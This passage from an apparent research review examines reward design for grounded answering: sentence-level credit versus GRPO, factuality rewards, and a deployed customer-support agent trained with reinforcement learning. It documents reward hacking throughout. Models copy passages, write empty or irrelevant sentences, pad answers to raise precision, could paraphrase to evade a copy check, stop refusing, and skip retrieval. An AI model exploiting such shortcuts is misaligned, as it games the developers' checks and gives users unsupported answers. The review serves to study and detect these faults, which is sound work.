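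The training program then takes each sentence's credit, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, both calculated over the sentences from all the sampled answers to a question. Suppose a model samples two answers to the Curious question, and the checker assigns full confidence to every sentence it accepts.

| Sentence | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under ASC |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1: a line copied from the perfume article | +1 | −0.58 |
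| Answer 1: "A singer is behind the fragrance Curious." | +1 | −0.58 |
| Answer 2: "Curious is a Britney Spears perfume, and she comes from McComb." | −1 | +1.73 |
| Answer 2: an unsupported remark about her schooldays | −1 | −0.58 |

The checker accepts both sentences of the first answer but only one sentence of the second, so the first answer gets a reward of 1 and the second gets 0.5. GRPO encourages the copied line and the empty sentence and discourages the only sentence that answers the question, while ASC does the reverse.

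A failing sentence never gets a positive advantage under ASC, because its credit is 0, the lowest possible. If any sentence in the pool has positive credit, the mean is above 0 and the failing sentence's advantage is negative. If none does, every advantage is zero and the group produces no update.

The guarantee applies only to failing sentences. A supported sentence can also get a negative advantage if its credit is below the group's average. The proof also does not limit how many sentences an answer contains.

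### Errors, content and reader preference

Pham and colleagues trained four models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on ASQA and RAGTruth, then tested them on those two datasets and three new ones. They compared ASC with the two penalties and with a plain sentence reward, which also scores sentences one at a time but pays 1 for any supported sentence, copied or not. A different language model, Gemma-4-31B, judged whether the passages supported the sentences that each model wrote itself. These are the averages for Qwen3.5-9B over the five datasets:

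| Training | Unsupported own sentences | Supported own sentences per answer | Copied words | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 4.9% |
| KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| KL and copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.16 | 30.9% | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 0.2% |

The model with the lowest error rate refused to answer four out of five questions. Error rate alone is therefore a poor way to judge which method is best, and the number of supported sentences matters as much.

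Across the twenty combinations of model and dataset, ASC cut the error rate by a median of 38% and raised the number of the model's own sentences that were supported by a median of 46%. The weakest models still made many mistakes. Llama-3.2-3B's error rate on ExpertQA, a set of questions written by experts, was still 25.0%, down from 40.5%.

Human annotators found a smaller gain. For each of 250 questions, they labelled one sentence that Llama-3.1-8B wrote before training and one it wrote after ASC, without knowing which was which. They judged 33.2% of sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after, a drop of about a quarter. Gemma's figures for the same model and dataset imply a drop of 38%. With 250 pairs, the difference between the two drops could be noise, but both measures show fewer unsupported sentences after training.

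Readers didn't clearly prefer the new answers. Two language-model graders compared whole answers, with 50% meaning no preference. ASC's answers won 51.0% and 49.1% of comparisons with the untrained models' answers. The plain sentence reward came close to ASC, at 49.5% and 48.0%, while the KL penalty scored 43.6% and 43.4% and the copy penalty 34.8% and 30.8%. Human annotators preferred ASC's answer to the untrained model's in 22 of 75 pairs and the reverse in 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their preference for ASC over the KL penalty was a little stronger, at 28 pairs to 14.

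The 46% increase in supported sentences made little difference to readers, partly because some of the new sentences replace copied ones and state the same facts in other words. Others may not help, because none of the three tests checks whether a sentence is relevant. On the lottery question, the ASC model got the tax rules right, then added a long sentence about cash payouts, annuities and payment schedules. The passage supports the whole sentence, so it can earn credit like the others. On the three datasets with reference answers, the share of reference points covered rose only from 45.0% to 46.8%.

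### Which parts of the method matter

Pham and colleagues removed one part at a time in experiments on Qwen3.5-9B. The error rates below are simple averages calculated from the separate results for the five datasets.

| Version | Unsupported own sentences | Supported own sentences per answer | Copied words | Empty sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22.2% | 13.3% |
| Without the copy test | 2.5% | 2.6 | 33.3% | 11.2% |
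| Without the emptiness test | 4.0% | 2.9 | 21.3% | 19.1% |
| One advantage per answer | 4.0% | 3.3 | 25.1% | 18.3% |
| Credit of 0 or 1 only | 3.5% | 3.0 | 20.9% | 12.8% |

Removing the copy test raises copying back above the untrained model's 28.1%. It also lowers the error rate slightly, because the model writes fewer sentences of its own to be judged.

The fourth row keeps the three tests but returns to GRPO's single advantage for the whole answer. Copying still stays below its original level, so the tests seem to be the main reason copying falls, while comparing individual sentences seems mainly to make them more accurate. Most of the weaker versions had only one training run, so small differences in this table may not be reliable.

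### Paraphrase and missing refusals

The copy test matches strings, so a model could pass it by changing every fifth word of a passage. The reward would favour this because the checker accepts sentences more often when they are closer to the source. Among the untrained models' own sentences, the checker accepted 74.8% of the third that least resembled any passage sentence and 91.4% of the third that most resembled one.

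The trained models hadn't exploited this by the end of their 922 training steps. They wrote fewer near-copies than the untrained models in 17 of the 20 combinations, and fewer sentences just under the copying threshold. Longer training might change this. A designer could add a second test based on overall similarity, though some facts are hard to reword.

The loss of refusals is more serious for a service that needs its agent to abstain. Untrained models refused 575 times across the test sets, and in 85.4% of those cases the passages lacked the answer. ASC models answered most of these questions. Graders preferred the refusals, and ASC won only 32.3% of 181 comparisons on these questions. Only 5.5% of the sentences in ASC's answers were unsupported, but the answers presumably just reported whatever related facts the passages contained.

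The credit rule gives nothing for a refusal that the checker finds empty or unsupported, so training discourages refusals whenever another sampled answer earns credit. An agent trained this way needs a separate reward for refusing to answer when its search has failed.

Search agents can also learn the copying shortcut. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to write cited research reports, using a language model to write new grading criteria during training. They give verbatim copying of retrieved text, which raises citation precision, as an example of a behaviour that such criteria can be used to detect and penalize. They don't report how common it was. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) reports that a length reward, meant to stop a model from pasting its context into the answer, made no significant difference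 to task performance. A separate reward for long answers depended on whether the text helped a language model reach the correct answer, so copying a true but useless sentence would not have earned it.

### Detail and relevance under factuality rewards

Models that answer from memory have a related problem when the reward covers only factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that a grader can confirm against web search results. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that an answer with one correct fact has the same perfect precision as an answer with fifty, and is much easier to write. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on whichever of ten sampled answers had the highest precision, precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of confirmed claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

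In their reinforcement learning runs, which started from that fine-tuned model, the answers got longer and drifted off the subject. The formula for the precision reward probably caused the extra length. With $F$ confirmed claims out of $T$, the reward was $F/(T+1)$. The added 1 prevents division by zero, but it also favors longer answers. If every claim is confirmed, an answer with one claim gets 0.5 and an answer with fifty gets 0.98.

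| Reward | Precision | Confirmed claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model answered that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The relevance term adds 0.1 when a language model prefers the new answer to the original model's, and this was enough to make the answers address the question again. A small bonus for detail without the relevance term made the answers worse.

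Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) repeated this training in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, but used a tenth of the steps and updated only a small set of added weights. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general questions, while the number of confirmed claims fell on both. A run this short can't refute the original result.

They also found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. They describe this as reward hacking, but the other methods that wrote full answers produced such claims in up to 46% of their biographies. The reward does create an incentive to add irrelevant claims, but there is no sign that it made them more common in this run.

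Another method they tested, FAITH, shortened answers to about one word. Its precision on general questions was 10.1% when answers without claims counted as zero, and 78.1% when they were excluded. The second figure alone would make FAITH look like the most accurate model in the comparison.

When the reward is the share of claims that are correct, a model can raise it by padding. Adding sixteen true but irrelevant claims to an answer with three correct claims and one wrong one raises its precision from 75% to 95% without removing the error. An all-or-nothing reward removes this reason to pad. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gave a reward of 1 if nothing in the answer contradicted the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise. With this reward, Qwen3-8B went from 30.0 claims per biography to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 to 8.6).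 Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 53.9, whereas a reward for the share of correct claims cut it to 42.2.

The KL penalty helped more here than it did for Pham and colleagues. With a coefficient of 0.001, the all-or-nothing reward also led to overly short answers, but raising the coefficient to 0.003 prevented this. Pham and colleagues claim that no coefficient removes the shortcuts, but they derived this from the formula and trained only with coefficients of 0 and 0.04, so other values may be worth testing on answers written from passages.

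### What to track during training

The reward can rise while any of the faults described here is present. A developer can tell the faults apart by measuring a few other quantities on the same questions at each checkpoint and comparing them with the model's values before training.

| Shortcut | What rises with the reward | What falls |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Copied share of words; answers with no sentence of the model's own | Supported own sentences per answer |
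| Writing less | Precision | Words per answer; supported own sentences; coverage |
| Empty sentences | Share of sentences the checker accepts from the question alone | Exact match or coverage; sometimes the copied share |
| Refusing | Refusals on questions the passages answer | Words per answer; error rate of own sentences |
| Irrelevant facts | Number of claims; precision | Preference for the answer over the original model's |

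The checker that counts supported sentences should be different from the one that computes the reward, because the agent may have learned to fool the reward checker. Answers without claims should count as zeros in the averages.

Pham and colleagues flag a shortcut when the copied share, the empty share or the refusal rate rises more than 3 points above the untrained model's, or when answers are less than 85% as long as that model's. Most of the problems appeared early. Under plain GRPO, Qwen3.5-9B's answers shrank within the first quarter of training, and its copied share passed 70% by the midpoint. A check after the first few hundred steps would have caught both.

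Their rule flags only increases in refusals, so it does not flag ASC, which nearly eliminated refusals on some models. Tracking refusals separately for questions the passages answer and questions they don't would also reveal that fault.

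## Combining the rewards in a deployed customer-support agent

Most of the rewards described so far were tried on benchmark questions. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) combined several of them to train an agent that now answers real customers. They work at T-Tech, the AI research arm of the Russian financial company T-Technology Group. The agent handles support chats about the company's referral programme, which pays customers for bringing in a friend.

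The agent is a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. It can look up a customer's applications and offers and search a knowledge base of 12 files, but it can't change anything in the customer's account. After each result, it either looks up something else or finishes by answering, asking a clarifying question, handing the chat to a human operator, or sending the customer back to general routing.

### Why operators' replies made poor targets

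The company had thousands of past replies from human operators, who can see records that the agent can't. An agent trained to imitate those replies may learn to state facts about a customer's application without having any way to check them.

Stoianov and colleagues had a GPT-5.2 agent split 2,760 replies into 8,680 factual claims and check each one against the knowledge base and the support agent's recorded tool results. The GPT-5.2 agent found full support for 74.8% of the claims, but only 54.8% of the replies had no unresolved claims. About half of the unsupported claims involved missing or incomplete customer records, and the rest involved rules or procedures that the documents didn't cover.

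The checker was designed to err toward flagging too much. In a test on 100 examples, 66% of its flags were correct, and it caught 90% of the claims that lacked support. If those rates hold for the whole set, the share of unsupported claims is closer to 19% than 25%. Most of these claims were probably true, since a manual review found operator mistakes in at most about 5% of the examples inspected.

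The unsupported claims became a list of fixes to make in the knowledge base. For example, one operator had told a customer that a status updates within 96 hours, which the knowledge base didn't mention, so an editor added the rule. The verified claims became coverage targets. During training, the agent earns credit for including what the operator told the customer, but only the information it could have found itself.

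Stoianov and colleagues had first tried a simpler fix, which failed. They asked a model to rewrite each reply using only supported claims, then fine-tuned the agent on the rewritten replies. That agent addressed the customer's request in 55.2% of test conversations, compared with 80.4% for an agent fine-tuned on filtered GPT-5.5 rollouts. Their explanation is that removing a claim can remove the part of the reply that resolved the request.

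### The reward, term by term

For a reply that contains text, the final reward is

$$R = \min\bigl(1,\; p\,(0.3+0.7c) + 0.2\,p\,q\bigr)\; w_{\text{rule}}\; w_{\text{traj}}$$

- $p$ is claim precision, judged against the evidence that the agent retrieved in that rollout. A reply with no factual claims can score at most 0.6.
- $c$ is coverage of the verified operator claims. A separate score for how well the reply meets the customer's request normally limits it, so correct facts about the wrong matter earn little.
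- $q$ is the share of the necessary knowledge-base sections that the agent retrieved. It is 0 when the conversation needs none.
- $w_{\text{rule}}$ falls from 1 towards 0.4 as the reply breaks more rules or misses the customer's request.
- $w_{\text{traj}}$ halves for each of three faults: a model call longer than 5,000 tokens, a long run of blank space, and a missing final tool call. It also falls when the whole rollout exceeds 5,000 generated tokens.

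The retrieval bonus, $0.2pq$, depends on precision, so finding the right section earns less if the reply also makes unsupported claims. *T-Search* (Tsymboi, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) trained another of the company's agents on recall alone, which was reasonable because that agent only returns a ranked list of passages and another model writes the answer.

GPT-5.5 assigns the precision and coverage scores using OpenPipe's *RULER*, in which one judge reads all the rollouts for a conversation together and scores them relative to each other. OpenPipe argues that ranking is easier for a model than absolute grading. It also argues that GRPO needs only the ranking, but this reward depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, because it multiplies them together and caps the total at 1.

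Like EchoSpec, the training program leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a change proposed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025).

Handing over to an operator is this agent's closest equivalent to abstaining, but it is rarely rewarded. A handoff earns credit if the customer's last message seems to ask for a person, or if the conversation needs no knowledge-base section and no rollout in the group looked up the customer's records. Otherwise it earns 0. An honest written refusal of an unanswerable request can score higher, because coverage counts as at least 0.5 if the program detects the refusal with a rule of thumb. By the formula, a refusal with no factual claims and no coverage of its own could then earn up to 0.39 before the bonus and penalties.

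### Two answers under two formulas

An earlier version of the reward combined precision and coverage as their harmonic mean, known as $F_1$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2pc}{p+c}$$

Suppose the operator's reply contains five verified claims, and the agent has retrieved every section it needs. Answer A gives one of the five claims and nothing else, so its precision is 1 and its coverage is 0.2. Answer B gives all five but adds five unsupported claims, so its precision is 0.5 and its coverage is 1, and neither answer incurs a penalty.

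| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| $F_1$ core | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| $F_1$ core plus bonus | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Final core | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Final core plus bonus | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The $F_1$ version clearly favours B, although half of B's claims have no support. The final version favours A only because of the bonus, which adds 0.2 to A's reward and 0.1 to B's. Half of the 4,270 training conversations needed no knowledge-base section, so $q$ was 0 in those conversations and B would still have received the higher reward.

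Using the final core instead of $F_1$ matters more when an answer has low coverage. At a coverage of 0.2, raising precision from 0.5 to 1 adds only 0.05 to $F_1$ but 0.22 to the final core. At zero coverage, $F_1$ is zero however well supported the answer is, while the final core is still $0.3p$.

With full coverage and full retrieval, the reward before penalties is $1.2p$, where $p$ is precision, so it reaches the cap of 1 when precision is 0.83. An answer with five supported claims and one unsupported claim therefore earns as much as an answer with no unsupported claims.

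### What each term changed

Stoianov and colleagues compared the rewards on 500 past conversations that the company's old bot had failed to close. The agent wrote the next reply, and GPT-5.5 judged it. The hallucination rate is the share of text answers flagged for making an unsupported statement, distorting or contradicting the evidence, or breaking a response rule. Intent match is the share of outcomes that address the customer's need, and the answer rate is the share of outcomes that are text answers.

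| Reward | Hallucination rate | Intent match | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 68.6% | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| Precision alone | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| Coverage alone | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| $F_1$ | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |
| $F_1$, retrieval bonus | 26.7% | 60.2% | 70.0% |
| $F_1$, bonus, rulebook penalty | 17.2% | 59.1% | 79.8% |
| Final core, bonus, rulebook penalty | 12.3% | 60.5% | 78.2% |
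| Final core, bonus, expert-derived checks | 8.1% | 70.5% | 89.3% |
| The same with length and format penalties (deployed) | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

The precision reward alone produced a cautious agent that often failed to deal with the request, as Chen and colleagues' work on their own precision reward would suggest. With the coverage reward alone, the agent hallucinated more than it did without training, because the reward did not penalize unsupported claims.

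Restricting coverage to verified claims lowered the $F_1$ agent's hallucination rate from 39.1% to 32.5%, with the same answer rate. Intent match was higher when the target included every operator claim, at 72.6%. The intent judge doesn't check whether claims are supported, so an invented payment date can count as addressing a question about payment. Some of the intent match that the agent lost in training may have come from such inventions.

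The rulebook penalty covers a fault that no check for supporting evidence can catch. For example, a tool may show the inviter's bonus when the customer in the chat is the invited friend. Telling the customer that amount would be accurate and supported by the evidence, but the rules forbid it. The hallucination rate also counts broken rules, so its fall from 26.7% to 17.2% doesn't necessarily mean that the agent's claims were better supported.

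The expert-derived checks came from support-quality assessors, who reviewed 674 of the agent's answers and described what was wrong with them. Stoianov and colleagues turned these comments into 14 yes-or-no checks, then kept the ten that flagged the agent in more than 5% of conversations and significantly more often than human operators. One recurring mistake was failing to say when a bonus would be paid. Replacing the rulebook penalty with these checks improved all three measures, including a ten-point rise in intent match. But the new version was also the first in this series to penalise missing the customer's request, so the checks may not account for all of the improvement.

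### Agents that stopped consulting their sources

The retrieval bonus was added because the agent almost stopped using the knowledge base in the early $F_1$ runs. It had learned common patterns in the answers and could often write a plausible reply without looking anything up.

With a weight of 0.2, the bonus increased retrieval of the relevant sections and cut the hallucination rate from 32.5% to 26.7%, though the agent also answered fewer customers. With a weight of 0.4, the hallucination rate was 30.7%, and the paper gives no intent match or answer rate for that run. The larger bonus may have helped less because the reward is capped. When precision and coverage are equal and the agent has retrieved everything it needs, the reward reaches the cap once both are 0.83 with the smaller weight, but only 0.71 with the larger one. Each rate comes from a few hundred answers, so the 4-point difference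 between the two weights could be chance.

Rewarding retrieval can also fail badly. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to query a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities. Part of one reward depended on how many of the model's queries returned an entity that appeared in its answer. Over 250 training steps, the share of questions the model answered correctly with an entity it had retrieved rose from 3.8% to 9.6%. Within the next 50 steps, the model went from three queries per question to one, and its exact-match score fell from 39.5% to zero.

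Sun and Kazakov suspect that the model had learned a shortcut of making one query, copying any entity from the result, and stopping. The collapse occurred in all four training runs. It didn't occur at the usual point in three further runs where the model could earn this part of the reward only after making two different successful queries.

T-Tech's bonus is harder to exploit because it rewards particular sections and shrinks when the answer contains unsupported claims. It still doesn't test whether the agent used what it retrieved.

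By the end of training, finding the evidence was no longer the main difficulty. When Stoianov and colleagues replaced the agent's search results with the correct material in 207 conversations that depended on the knowledge base, the hallucination rate only fell from 8.3% to 8.2%. The knowledge base is only about 47,000 tokens long, so we can infer little from this about agents that search the web.

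### Reinforcement learning against imitation

The main alternative was supervised fine-tuning. GPT-5.5 worked through real conversations with the same tools, drafting, criticising and then revising each reply. Stoianov and colleagues removed the rollouts whose answers the hallucination judge had flagged, then trained the same Qwen model to reproduce the remaining 8,178.

| | Fine-tuned agent | Final GRPO agent |
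|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Used information from outside the evidence | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Distorted the evidence | 10.2% | 8.0% |
| Broke a response rule | 12.2% | 6.3% |
| Intent match | 80.4% | 71.5% |
| Answer rate | 60.2% | 88.9% |

An answer can have more than one of these faults. The GRPO agent nearly stopped adding outside information, but it distorted its evidence almost as often as the fine-tuned agent did. Stoianov and colleagues illustrate the difference with two invented replies. In the first, a fine-tuned agent promises a bonus within eight days, though no source gives that deadline. In the second, a GRPO agent reads that a *status* updates within 96 hours and tells the customer the *bonus* will arrive by then.

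The hallucination rates cover only text answers, and the GRPO agent gave many more of those than the fine-tuned agent. Per hundred conversations, it gave about 81 acceptable answers (those without a flag), compared with about 52 for the fine-tuned agent. The number of bad, flagged answers was roughly the same, at 7.6 for the GRPO agent and 8.2 for the fine-tuned agent.

The GRPO agent's lower intent match is a drawback on this test, and it appeared again on 500 conversations from two weeks later (69.3% against 77.2%). The agent kept its lower hallucination rate there too, at 7.1% against 11.2%. GPT-5.5 was the judge in both training and testing, but the GRPO agent also had the lower hallucination rate when three other models were used as judges, with estimates between 1.5% and 9.5%.

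Fine-tuning followed by GRPO gave a compromise, with a hallucination rate of 9.4%, an intent match of 74.2% and an answer rate of 77.0%.

### Tests on live customers

In a nine-day trial, Stoianov and colleagues randomly assigned 19,118 customers to the existing bot or one of four agents. They measured automation, the share of conversations closed without a human operator. Professional assessors also reviewed 800 conversations from each of the three trained agents for critical errors, without knowing which agent had handled them.

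| | Automation | Operator time per customer | Critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing bot | 63.3% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.2% | −29.2% | – |
| Fine-tuned agent | 82.2% | −26.9% | 3.1% |
| GRPO, style reward | 78.6% | −11.0% | 2.8% |
| GRPO, final reward | 84.4% | −28.6% | 0.9% |

The assessors found unsupported factual claims in 5.0% of the fine-tuned agent's answers and 0.6% of the final GRPO agent's. This is the best evidence that the training made answers better supported, because people judged answers the agents gave to real customers. It also agrees with the offline finding that the GRPO agent rarely used outside information.

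The offline measures of helpfulness were a poor guide to performance in deployment. The fine-tuned agent had the higher intent match but closed slightly fewer conversations. The style reward replaced coverage with a score based mostly on how closely a reply followed templates of good operator answers. The agent trained with it won 74.2% of the decided comparisons with the final agent on that criterion, but its automation was almost 6 points lower.

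Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, report more encouraging results from the digital bank Nubank. Among successive versions of an agent that traces undelivered cards, those with fewer failures on offline checks also had higher customer satisfaction and automation. The checks tested for specific failures, such as not consulting the delivery data, which may predict live results better than resemblance to a template. But later versions also gained new tools, which could have improved both the offline and the live results.

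T-Tech then tested the final agent against the existing bot for eight days, with about 17,600 conversations on each side.

| | Existing bot | Final GRPO agent |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Repeat contact within 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Repeat contact within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Reviewed interactions with any consultation error | 25.9% | 9.3% |
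| Mean customer rating | 4.45 | 4.38 |

The 95% confidence interval for the rise in automation is 16.4 to 18.8 points. A separate review of 722 conversation segments found critical errors in 0.7% of the agent's segments, well below the company's limit of 5%. The small fall in customer ratings wasn't statistically significant, and customers rated fewer than one in ten of their conversations with the agent.

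A conversation can close without the problem being resolved, because the customer may give up or come back the next day. As Gupta and colleagues point out, a company can usually raise satisfaction by sending difficult cases to people, which reduces automation. An agent that avoids handoffs could raise automation but lower satisfaction. Repeat contacts fell here while automation rose, which counts against that explanation. But the gap had narrowed to 2.9 points after five days, and the paper doesn't report repeat contacts separately for the conversations that the agent closed. A customer may also return about something else.

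The eight-day test compared two whole systems. The old bot followed a hand-built decision tree, while its replacement had a language model, a revised knowledge base and an extra tool for finding missing applications. That tool can account for at most 2 percentage points of the rise, because the agent used it in 2.0% of conversations. GPT-5.5 reached 85.2% automation in the earlier trial without any of this training, so much of the gain over the old bot probably came from a capable language model with good tools. No live test changed one reward term at a time. Even the style and final rewards differed in several terms, so the separate effects of coverage, the retrieval bonus and the expert-derived checks are known only from the offline comparison.
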